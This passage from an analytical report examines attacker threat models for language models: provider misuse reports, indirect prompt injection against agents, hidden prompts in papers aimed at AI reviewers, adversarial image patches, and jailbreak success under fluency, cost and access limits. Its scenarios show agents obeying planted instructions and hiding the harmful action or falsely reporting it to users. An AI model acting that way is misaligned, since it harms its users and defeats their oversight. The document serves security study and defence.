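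The plain-request figures don't show how often models comply with harmful requests in general. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in an earlier trial, then favoured those that most of the other models had handled safely. An answer could also count as unsafe for treating the harmful act as acceptable, even if it gave no practical help.

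The automated judge was a larger source of error. On human-labelled answers, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers in the main test even if all of them had been harmless. It flagged 18.7% under attack, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there, perhaps because more of the answers were plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

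The percentages are therefore rough, and the comparison between techniques is less reliable than it looks. Maple and colleagues found that answers written as stories were among the harder ones to judge, so false alarms may account for part of role-play's lead.

### What misusers ask for

The companies that run the models have published many cases of misuse, and a large share of the requests in them are mundane. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, covers two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications.

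According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operation used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operation used it to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled campaigns from before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

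Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT for an even more ordinary task, writing internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating material for the campaign. Much of what the fake centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

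Scammers made similar requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements and translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud. This group most often asked for translations, but also got the model to produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

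ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group that asked for comments insulting a Chinese dissident. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him but produced comments and images for the group's campaign against American data centres.

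Hackers ask AI models to carry out tasks as well as to produce text. Anthropic found that, over the eight months to August 2026, agents carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, an attacker who had broken into a software company collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 of its customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), summarises an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking. About 67% of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

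### How often attackers use special inputs

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many misusers relied on jailbreaks and how many simply asked. In the influence campaigns and scams, plain requests seem to have been the usual method, as one would expect, since a scammer doesn't need a jailbreak to get a message translated. OpenAI's June report mentions refusals but no jailbreaks, and Antoniuk's account of the October campaigns doesn't mention jailbreaks either.

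Special inputs are probably more common where models usually refuse. The hacker used the contest story only after Gemini had refused the direct request. Criminals also sell jailbreaking as a service. Google found that Xanthorox, sold as an independent AI model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers may have typed plain requests and left the jailbreak to the seller, so counting unusual prompts would not show how many attackers could write a jailbreak themselves.

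We can't determine the proportions from the published cases. Anthropic says it reported the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". A jailbreak that worked and escaped detection would not appear in any report, and developers have a reason to leave out the wording of those they find. Maple and colleagues withheld their attack prompts partly to avoid helping attackers.

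The cases still show that attackers can do harm with prompts that contain no trick. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not have stopped the Russians from having their reports written. To prevent that, the provider would have had to learn who they were and what the reports were for.

### The provider as an observer

A misuser does face an observer, because the company that runs the model can inspect what its users do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes automated detection tools, an enforcement team and investigators who review suspicious activity and ban accounts. Misusers have a reason to avoid attention, since a ban cuts off their access, at least until they open another account. Premise 2, that attackers need to go unnoticed, is therefore partly true of misuse.

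These observers differ from the casual onlooker in research on small changes, who sees one picture and either notices something or doesn't. A provider has no harmless original of the prompt to compare it with, so there is no difference to notice. Its software can also read the exact characters of a prompt, including any that don't show on the screen, so it may catch an edit that people can't see.

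Providers also look beyond single prompts. OpenAI (2025) says it concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". The evidence in its 2026 reports includes the language of the prompts, the hours when users were active, their use of software to disguise their location, and matches between ChatGPT's answers and social media posts. Rewording one prompt would change almost none of this evidence.

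To hide from a provider, an attacker has to look like an ordinary customer, which can favour readable prompts. Suppose a gibberish jailbreak always works, but the provider bans the account one time in five. A plausible story works half the time, but leads to a ban one time in 200. By the calculation used earlier for repeated attacks, the gibberish succeeds 1/0.2 = 5 times per account on average and the story 0.5/0.005 = 100 times.

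The story succeeds more often because it resembles what other customers write, no matter how much it differs from the attacker's first attempt. What counts as suspicious also depends on the provider's software, and an attacker who knows how that software works can write prompts to get past it. We would learn little about a prompt's resemblance to other customers' prompts, or about its chances of getting past the software, by measuring what people notice.

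Attackers can also avoid a provider's attention in ways that don't depend on how they word their prompts. In Anthropic's report, one group used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so its activity ran under somebody else's account. OpenAI found that attackers may use different companies' models for different parts of an operation, in which case each company sees only some of the requests.

The provider's supervision can still prevent a lot of harm. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layered safeguards, some of them secret, have clearly protected users from harmful content. But they warn that secrecy and complexity keep outside researchers from testing the safeguards thoroughly, so weaknesses may go undiscovered until someone exploits them.

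Some attackers have no provider watching them. OpenAI says China's covert influence strategy emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own computers. These operators can type anything, try as often as they like, and retrain the model if it refuses.

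## When the attacker is an outsider: instructions planted in what an agent reads

When an outsider plants instructions in somebody else's inbox, the agent's user is the victim and might notice that something is wrong. Perceptibility therefore matters again, whereas a person who misuses a language model usually has nobody nearby to deceive. But the planted text is only one of the things the user might notice.

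### An email that gives orders

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to check her inbox for anything urgent. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and gives her a tidy summary of her other messages, and she misses the deadline.

The example follows a scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that an outsider places in material an agent reads while working for its user. The outsider needs only a way to put text in front of the agent, not the user's password or access to her computer. For agents that use a browser, Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route for an injection.

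The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Developers add markers to show which parts come from the user and which from a tool, such as an email reader. They train the model to treat text from tools as information rather than as instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They trained a simple classifier to identify the source marked on a piece of text from a model's internal activity. When they marked text that sounded like a user as coming from a tool, the classifier still assigned a 79% to 88% probability to the user being the source in three models. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

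An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on what it finds, such as following a project's configuration file. Whether an action is wrong therefore depends on the context, which isn't the case for giving someone instructions for a weapon. For example, sending a file to an accountant is helpful if the user wants it sent, but it is a leak if the request came only from a planted message.

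### Who could notice

The planted text, the agent's actions and its final answer could each give the attack away, and different observers may see each of them.

| What could give the attack away | Who could see it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | The user, other readers, security software | The user has left the reading to the agent |
| Agent's actions | The user, the company that runs the agent | The record is long and technical |
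| Final answer | The user | It doesn't mention the harmful action |

A limit on changes to the input could apply only to the first row. But the user may never open the marketing email, because she has an assistant so that she doesn't have to read such things. Most agents also keep a record of their actions that she could check, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They conclude that an attack stays hidden in practice if the final answer contains no clue to it.

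How much the attacker needs that silence depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. If the assistant mentions that it marked the contract email as read, the user can open the email and still meet the deadline, so this attack has to go unnoticed until the deadline passes. If the assistant has already sent a confidential document to a stranger, telling the user won't get it back. Silence can still help the attacker after a leak, because a user who learns that a password was stolen can change it.

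### Hidden text and text that nobody reads

Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, up to October 2025, and classified each by the visibility of its payload, the text or image that carries the attacker's instructions. They counted 10 with visible payloads and 27 with invisible ones, and concluded that attackers had moved towards stealth.

| Class of payload | Papers | What a person who looked would find |
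|---|---|---|
| Visible | 10 | Plain instructions |
| Invisible through "semantics" | 11 | Text that doesn't mean anything to a reader |
| Invisible through "context" | 10 | Instructions buried in a large amount of other material |
| Invisible through "encoding" | 3 | Text in a code or an unusual format |
| Invisible through "vision" | 3 | Nothing unusual |

Most of the "invisible" payloads are therefore visible to anyone who looks for them. A string of gibberish is conspicuous once someone sees it, and buried instructions go unnoticed only if nobody reads that far. Wang and colleagues describe only the last class, 3 papers out of 37, as imperceptible to people. The counts measure how often researchers study each method rather than how often attackers use it, and they include 17 papers in which the instructions come from the person typing the prompt.

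An attacker doesn't need to disguise planted instructions that no person will read. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Instructions planted in an existing review of the product lead the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted five stars. Other shoppers could read the planted instructions and report them, so this attacker has more reason to disguise them than one who plants them in a private email. The need for disguise also depends on the user's reading habits, because someone who skims every message before asking for a summary might spot instructions that another user would never see.

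### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to judge submitted papers, and some of these reviewers get help from a language model. Some researchers have put instructions for AI reviewers in their own papers and hidden them from human readers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

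These authors had a strong reason to hide the text, because a reviewer or editor who saw it would probably treat it as misconduct. A manuscript with the hidden text looks much like one without it to a human reader, but the model receives whole extra sentences. This real case of people hiding a change to an input from other people counts against any claim that attackers never need to do so.

It differs from the small-change rule in other ways. The authors wrote the manuscripts themselves, and no reviewer had a clean copy for comparison. The hidden text could be many characters long. Software could also find it easily, since searches for phrases such as "give a positive review" turned up the 18 papers.

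The true number may be higher, because authors could include the instructions during review and remove them before publication. Some people defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, although it allows that some authors may have naively copied the text from others.

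Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that ordinary, visible edits to a paper's presentation, such as rewriting the abstract or strengthening the list of contributions, can systematically sway AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A human editor could read such a paper in full and find nothing improper. Concealment matters much less to an author who only wants to influence the AI reviewer than to one who wants to give it a blatant order.

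Many other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers, which show that a product is vulnerable but not that criminals are exploiting it. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an email invitation let an attacker locate a person, steal data and switch on a boiler. The victim might notice the heating come on without knowing that an invitation had caused it. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin.

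### Pictures that take over a computer

Gilmer and colleagues could not find an attacker who needed a changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that may have this requirement. Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots. A program labels the buttons and text in the screenshot, a model decides what to do next and writes commands, and the computer carries them out. An attacker can alter a picture so that the model writes the attacker's commands whenever the picture appears on the screen. The paper calls such a picture a malicious image patch.

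The method closely resembles the attacks on image classifiers:

minimise L(f(p, s + δ), y) over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and δ = 0 outside the picture

Here s is the screenshot, p is all the text the model receives (including the user's request), and y is the sequence of commands the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the model f is likely to output y. The attacker controls only one picture on the screen, such as the desktop background or an image in a social media post. In the tests, one target output opened a pornographic website and another filled the computer's memory.

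A patch designed for one screen failed on every other screen, so Aichberger and colleagues designed patches to work across twelve user requests and twelve screen layouts, then tested them under new conditions. The columns below show results with the least and most randomness in the model's word choice.

| Test | Least randomness | Most randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used in the design | 100% | 90–93% |
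| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests, screens and labelling program | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| A model not used in the design | 0% | 0% |

The patch in the last row was designed for three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model. It hijacked each of them at least 91% of the time but never worked on a fourth version from the same family. An attacker therefore has to know or guess which model the victim's agent uses, and have a copy of it.

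Citing earlier research, they set the limit at 25/255 to keep the changes imperceptible. That is about three times the usual limit for small photographs. For the desktop background, they weakened the change towards the edges of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255. People in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment noticed many changes at 8/255, so an attentive viewer who also had the original might well notice the change to the social media picture.

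But the user normally doesn't have the original. The attacker can choose any picture that people might download or share, as long as it looks like an ordinary wallpaper or post. The picture is therefore what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input, not the missing case. An attacker who had to tamper with a picture that somebody else would check, such as an advertiser's approved banner, would come closer.

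An attacker could often achieve the same thing with plain text. Dziemian and colleagues found that people could hijack screen-reading agents with text planted in sidebars and advertisements. Text attacks also transfer better between models. Of the planted instructions that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. A text attack doesn't require a copy of the model, or the roughly 74,000 rounds of calculation needed to make the patch for three models.

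Pictures can serve an attacker better than text when many people will see the post. Readers might report a post that openly told AI agents to visit a website, but they might share an attractive photograph. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack that worked on one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. They also argue that filters are getting better at catching malicious text, while altered pictures remain hard to detect. The patch helps the attacker hide from both readers and software, but it doesn't have to match an original image to do so.

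### A competition to hijack agents unnoticed

Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped design it. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) says the competition aimed to find out whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing.

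The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a screen. Each scenario gave the participant one place to plant text and one harmful action to cause. The harmful action was always related to the user's task, so an agent sorting email might mark the wrong message as read, and one fixing a bug might insert a security hole.

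In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. First, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its commands with the expected one. Second, an automated judge scored the final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the response needed at least 7 on each. One criterion was always whether the response concealed both the planted instructions and the harmful action. An agent that warned the user would score 0 or 1, and one that complied but hinted at where the idea came from would score 4 to 6. Some scenarios also required a convincing false explanation.

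Both conditions applied in 32 scenarios. Seven used only the check on the action, so an attack could succeed there regardless of what the user was told, and two used only the judge. None of the eight earlier agent tests in Dziemian and colleagues' comparison required concealment.

The success rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. It excludes four scenarios from a pilot round. The most and least vulnerable models were far apart:

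| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Harmful actions that also passed the judge | about 53% | about 24% |
| Success of 2,679 attacks that had worked before | 45% | 2.5% |

The third row shows how much the concealment requirement matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its response passed the judge in 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. An attacker who didn't care what the user learned afterwards would have succeeded about twice as often. With Claude Opus 4.5, the response failed the judge in roughly three quarters of the cases where the model took the harmful action. Such responses could help a user limit the damage, but only if she read them in time.

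Participants gained little by hiding the planted text. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to sort the attempts by strategy, with about four labels for each attempt. Attempts that disguised the text succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.5% for those that gave the agent a plausible reason and 4.3% for those that included fake reasoning. No human was reading the emails and web pages during the competition, so disguise had nobody to fool. These figures suggest that agents follow openly written instructions about as readily as disguised ones, but they don't show how many victims would have spotted either kind.

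The judge also stood in for a real user, but it saw one response and was told what to look for. The woman with the inbox might have been expecting an email about her contract, so she could become suspicious of a summary that the judge would pass. A busy user might miss a hint that would lead the judge to fail a summary.

### Why the results are called an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn (one response to the user, which may include several actions). Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact command they had to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know which emails were in the inbox or which tools the assistant had. The organisers also asked companies to switch off separate filters that might have blocked attacks.

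The rates are less convincing as an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve, because they average over beginners' failures and early drafts, while a criminal can reuse whatever works best. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants also couldn't build up an attack over several turns, which might have worked better.

Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker needs on average 1/0.085 ≈ 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1/0.005 = 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. But a message that the agent reports to the user could expose the whole campaign, so the attacker has a reason to care about failed attempts too.

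### Newer models

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, with scenarios involving irreversible harm such as leaked data and unintended payments. A later bounty, also lasting three weeks, covers agents in software that companies deploy.

Later models did much better in tests, but the results depend heavily on the number of attempts. The figures in the first row below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder. The tests used different attacks and settings, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

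| Model and setting | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | – | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | – | 2.0% within 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some combinations of task and attack are much harder than others, so persistence helps less than the calculation implies. The screen figures for Opus 4.6 are for the model without extra safeguards. Adding them reduced success within 200 attempts to 57.1%. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)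 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also resisted most attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version. Users' direct attempts to override one version's instructions succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These success rates come from OpenAI's tests and don't measure how likely a particular company is to suffer a breach.

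*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports much higher rates. Indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 about 66% of the time, compared with 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included legal work, and planted text made an agent send confidential messages to the wrong person in up to 88.2% of attempts. One smaller model did better than the GPT models because it read less carefully and often missed the planted text.

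*INFUSE* (October 2026) found that, averaged across models, 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Better models can also help the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), AI agents searched for planted text that would work and learned from earlier successes. Stronger attacking models succeeded more often. An existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the new one broke 6 with 25 queries. The best models are now hard to hijack in many settings, but resisting one set of attacks doesn't guarantee that they will resist the next.

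### What has to go unnoticed

The attacker mainly needs the agent's actions, and what it tells the user about them, to seem normal. In the inbox example, the attack fails if the assistant says, "I marked the contract email as read because a marketing message told me to." But it can succeed even if the marketing message is full of strange instructions, as long as nobody opens it.

The distance between two inputs doesn't measure this. Changing one word in the planted message could make the assistant hide the contract email instead of a newsletter, while replacing the whole message with a different advertisement might not change what the assistant does. Even edits that keep the meaning can have large effects. When Ye and colleagues planted invented reasoning that imitated a model's own style, the success rate was 61%. It fell to 10% when they reworded the text to remove the style but keep the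 argument.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define security by the effect of outside text on what the agent does. For the same user request, they compare the chance of a forbidden answer or action when an attacker wrote the outside text with the chance when the text is harmless:

| P(violation with attacker's text) − P(violation with harmless text) | ≤ ε

Here ε limits how much the attacker can change the chance of a violation, whereas in the norm ball it limited how far the attacker could change the input. The two texts can be very different, but they must contain the same information that the agent is allowed to use, so the agent can still summarise an email without obeying it.

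Even under this definition, whether the user would notice a violation depends on what she asked for, what she already knows and when she checks. If the summary leaves out the contract email, it will look complete to her if she has never heard of the contract, but she will wonder about the omission if a colleague has told her to expect the email.

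## Limiting the attacker by fluency, cost, access or payload

No rule about the input can determine what a user will notice, but researchers have tried other ways to limit attackers of language models. Some require the attacker's text to resemble ordinary text. Others limit the resources the attacker can use, the parts of the system they can reach, or what the attack must deliver.

### Fluency

Computer searches for jailbreaks often produce strings that nobody would write. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker submit any prompt as long as each short stretch of it is about as predictable as ordinary text. This limit applies to the prompt itself, so it doesn't require an original prompt for comparison.

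Their measure, perplexity, is higher for less predictable text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Boreiko and colleagues took a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code, and counted how often each token came straight after each other token. The chance that token b follows token a is:

P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a appears)

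They add one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a chance of zero. Eight tokens in a row contain seven neighbouring pairs, and their perplexity is:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If every token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, so a pair of adjacent tokens is a 2-gram. The researchers also tried longer runs, but pairs were best at separating ordinary text from gibberish.

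The perplexity limit is set at 38,276 because 99.9% of eight-token stretches of ordinary text score below it. Every such stretch of a prompt has to stay under the limit, but the limit is loose. A stretch in which six adjacent token pairs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance and the seventh has a 1 in a billion chance has a perplexity of about 7,200, well below the limit.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five published attacks on ten open-weight models. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, search for strings that often look like gibberish, while the other three aim for more natural text. The researchers then made each attack adaptive by redesigning it with knowledge of the defence.

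| Attack | Success without the filter | With the filter, attack unchanged | With the filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter seemed to stop PRS completely, but it lowered the adapted version's success rate by only seven percentage points. Attacks that aim for natural text were much weaker, with or without the filter. But in Maple and colleagues' benchmark, readable role-play did best. The results probably differ because PRS tailors its string to each model through a long search, whereas Maple and colleagues applied known techniques.

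The adapted strings would still look odd to a person. One includes the words "people mention place daily life". On Llama 2 7B, one of the smaller models, the strings' median perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. The filter checks whether neighbouring tokens often occur together, so a sentence can pass without making sense.

A stricter limit works better against attackers but blocks more ordinary users. When the researchers lowered it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Even the generous limit blocks many requests in some languages other than English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English requests, the filter blocked one of the originals, 29% of the German versions, 69% of the Finnish ones, and none of the Chinese or Korean ones.

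The reason given for limiting attackers to fluent prompts is that some systems already filter prompts by perplexity, so an attack has to pass those filters to work. This limit depends on the filter rather than the attacker. Someone typing a jailbreak doesn't need to make it readable to another person, and someone running an open-weight model at home faces no filter either. A fluency limit also doesn't restrict persuasive attackers, since a plausible cover story is as fluent as an honest request.

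The perplexity limit is more useful as a bounded test, like the norm ball for images. It lets researchers compare very different attacks under one exact rule, which was Boreiko and colleagues' main aim.

### Cost

A defence can increase the computation an attack needs without making it fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues also tested a filter that uses the target model itself to calculate perplexity. When adapted to this filter, the PRS attack succeeded as often as it did against the filter based on pairs, but needed over four times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter creates a false sense of security, because a test that limits computation may end before the attack succeeds.

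*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple way to combine success with effort:

cost per success = average amount spent per attempt / success rate

The table applies this formula to Boreiko and colleagues' results for 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. The unit is 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. The last column is approximate because they report the median computation instead of the average.

| Filter | Success | Computation per request | Computation per success |
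|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Pairs of tokens | 62% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Target model's own perplexity | 62% | 23.4 | 37.7 |

The filters have the same success rate, but one roughly doubles the compute an attacker needs and the other raises it tenfold. Even the larger amount would take only about six minutes per success on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Computation is also an incomplete measure of effort, because someone who copies a jailbreak from a website does no computation. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this but expect developers to block widely shared jailbreaks in newer models.

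Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set no tight budget for attackers. They studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods tuned to it, including automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences let through over 90% of these attacks.

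MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, let through 2% of a fixed collection of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a separate program that looks for planted instructions, missed 71% of the adaptive attacks, fewer than the other detectors did. Against MELON, which runs an agent's task twice and compares its actions, an automated search's success rate rose from 76% with no information about the defence to 95% with full information.

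Nasr and colleagues justify the large budget by the standards of computer security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker has plenty of resources. In their view, a defence that a cluster of chips can break in a day isn't secure. But they also say they did not study how hard each defence is to break, so their results show that one should not trust these defences against a determined attacker, but not how many criminals would find the effort worthwhile.

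The attackers' skill and number matter as well as computation. On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every test. A test counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so a single attacker would usually do worse, unless the participants shared what they had found.

Many published success rates don't show these differences. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the usual rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that succeeds only on the last query allowed. It proposes a score that gives a success less credit the more queries it took. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons leave each attack with its original search settings, so one method may beat another only because it had more tries.

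Results Anthropic published in September 2026 show how much the attacker's budget can matter. In coding tasks, planted instructions from a fixed collection hijacked Claude Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time. For a second coding test, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each. It hijacked Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a detector for planted instructions, the number fell to 18.

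The attacker's budget also affected which model looked safer. Across all kinds of task in the fixed collection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The trained attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on Opus 5. Anthropic describes the test with the trained attacker as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and risk being detected with each attempt.

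A limit on money is easier to relate to a real attacker than a limit on computation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking. They put together 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, then 500 chosen by experts.

| Model, July 2026 | Random combinations that worked | Expert combinations that worked | Cost of finding one at random |
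|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | unknown |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%, so a skilled attacker needs far fewer attempts. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has the researchers' toolkit of 67 techniques. An attacker can also choose among companies, so the relevant price is that of the cheapest model good enough for the job.

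The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so the two zeros don't show that an adaptive attacker would fail. AI4I (2026), an Italian AI institute, found that almost all the confirmed jailbreaks in its tests of leading models came from attacks that rewrote a prompt after a refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewriting gained little. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model.

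A budget is therefore a realistic limit for many attackers, though it describes an amateur acting alone better than a government agency. It is also unstable, because the price of an attack can fall to almost nothing once somebody publishes it.

### Access

An attacker's access consists of the channels they can write to and what they can see in return. Developers can partly check this access by listing who can put text into each part of a system, but they can't check a user's attention this way.

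Researchers make different assumptions about the attacker's access. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), the attacker is a customer who can send unlimited prompts and learn from every reply, but can't see the model's parameters or hidden instructions. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker can only send emails to someone else's assistant. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also considers an attacker who breaks into a data source and controls what a tool returns to the model.

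*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects that some earlier tests let an outsider change anything in the agent's surroundings, which overstates what real outsiders can do. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) is stricter and lets the attacker only insert text at set places in a document, message or tool result, not edit or delete what is already there. However, the program that writes the attacks receives the user's request and the expected result, so a test can realistically limit what the attacker writes and still give them information a stranger would rarely have.

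*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes access along three axes. Its formal model covers agents that turn the user's request into a fixed plan before they read anything from outsiders. A separate program, the monitor, allows or blocks each action.

| Axis | What it describes | Possible settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the attacker sees of the agent | The messages that reach them; also the timing of each step; also which actions the monitor refuses |
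| Control | When the model departs from its plan | The attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when it obeys |
| Injection | What an obeyed instruction can do | Make one tool call; run a whole program; corrupt an answer that the plan uses |

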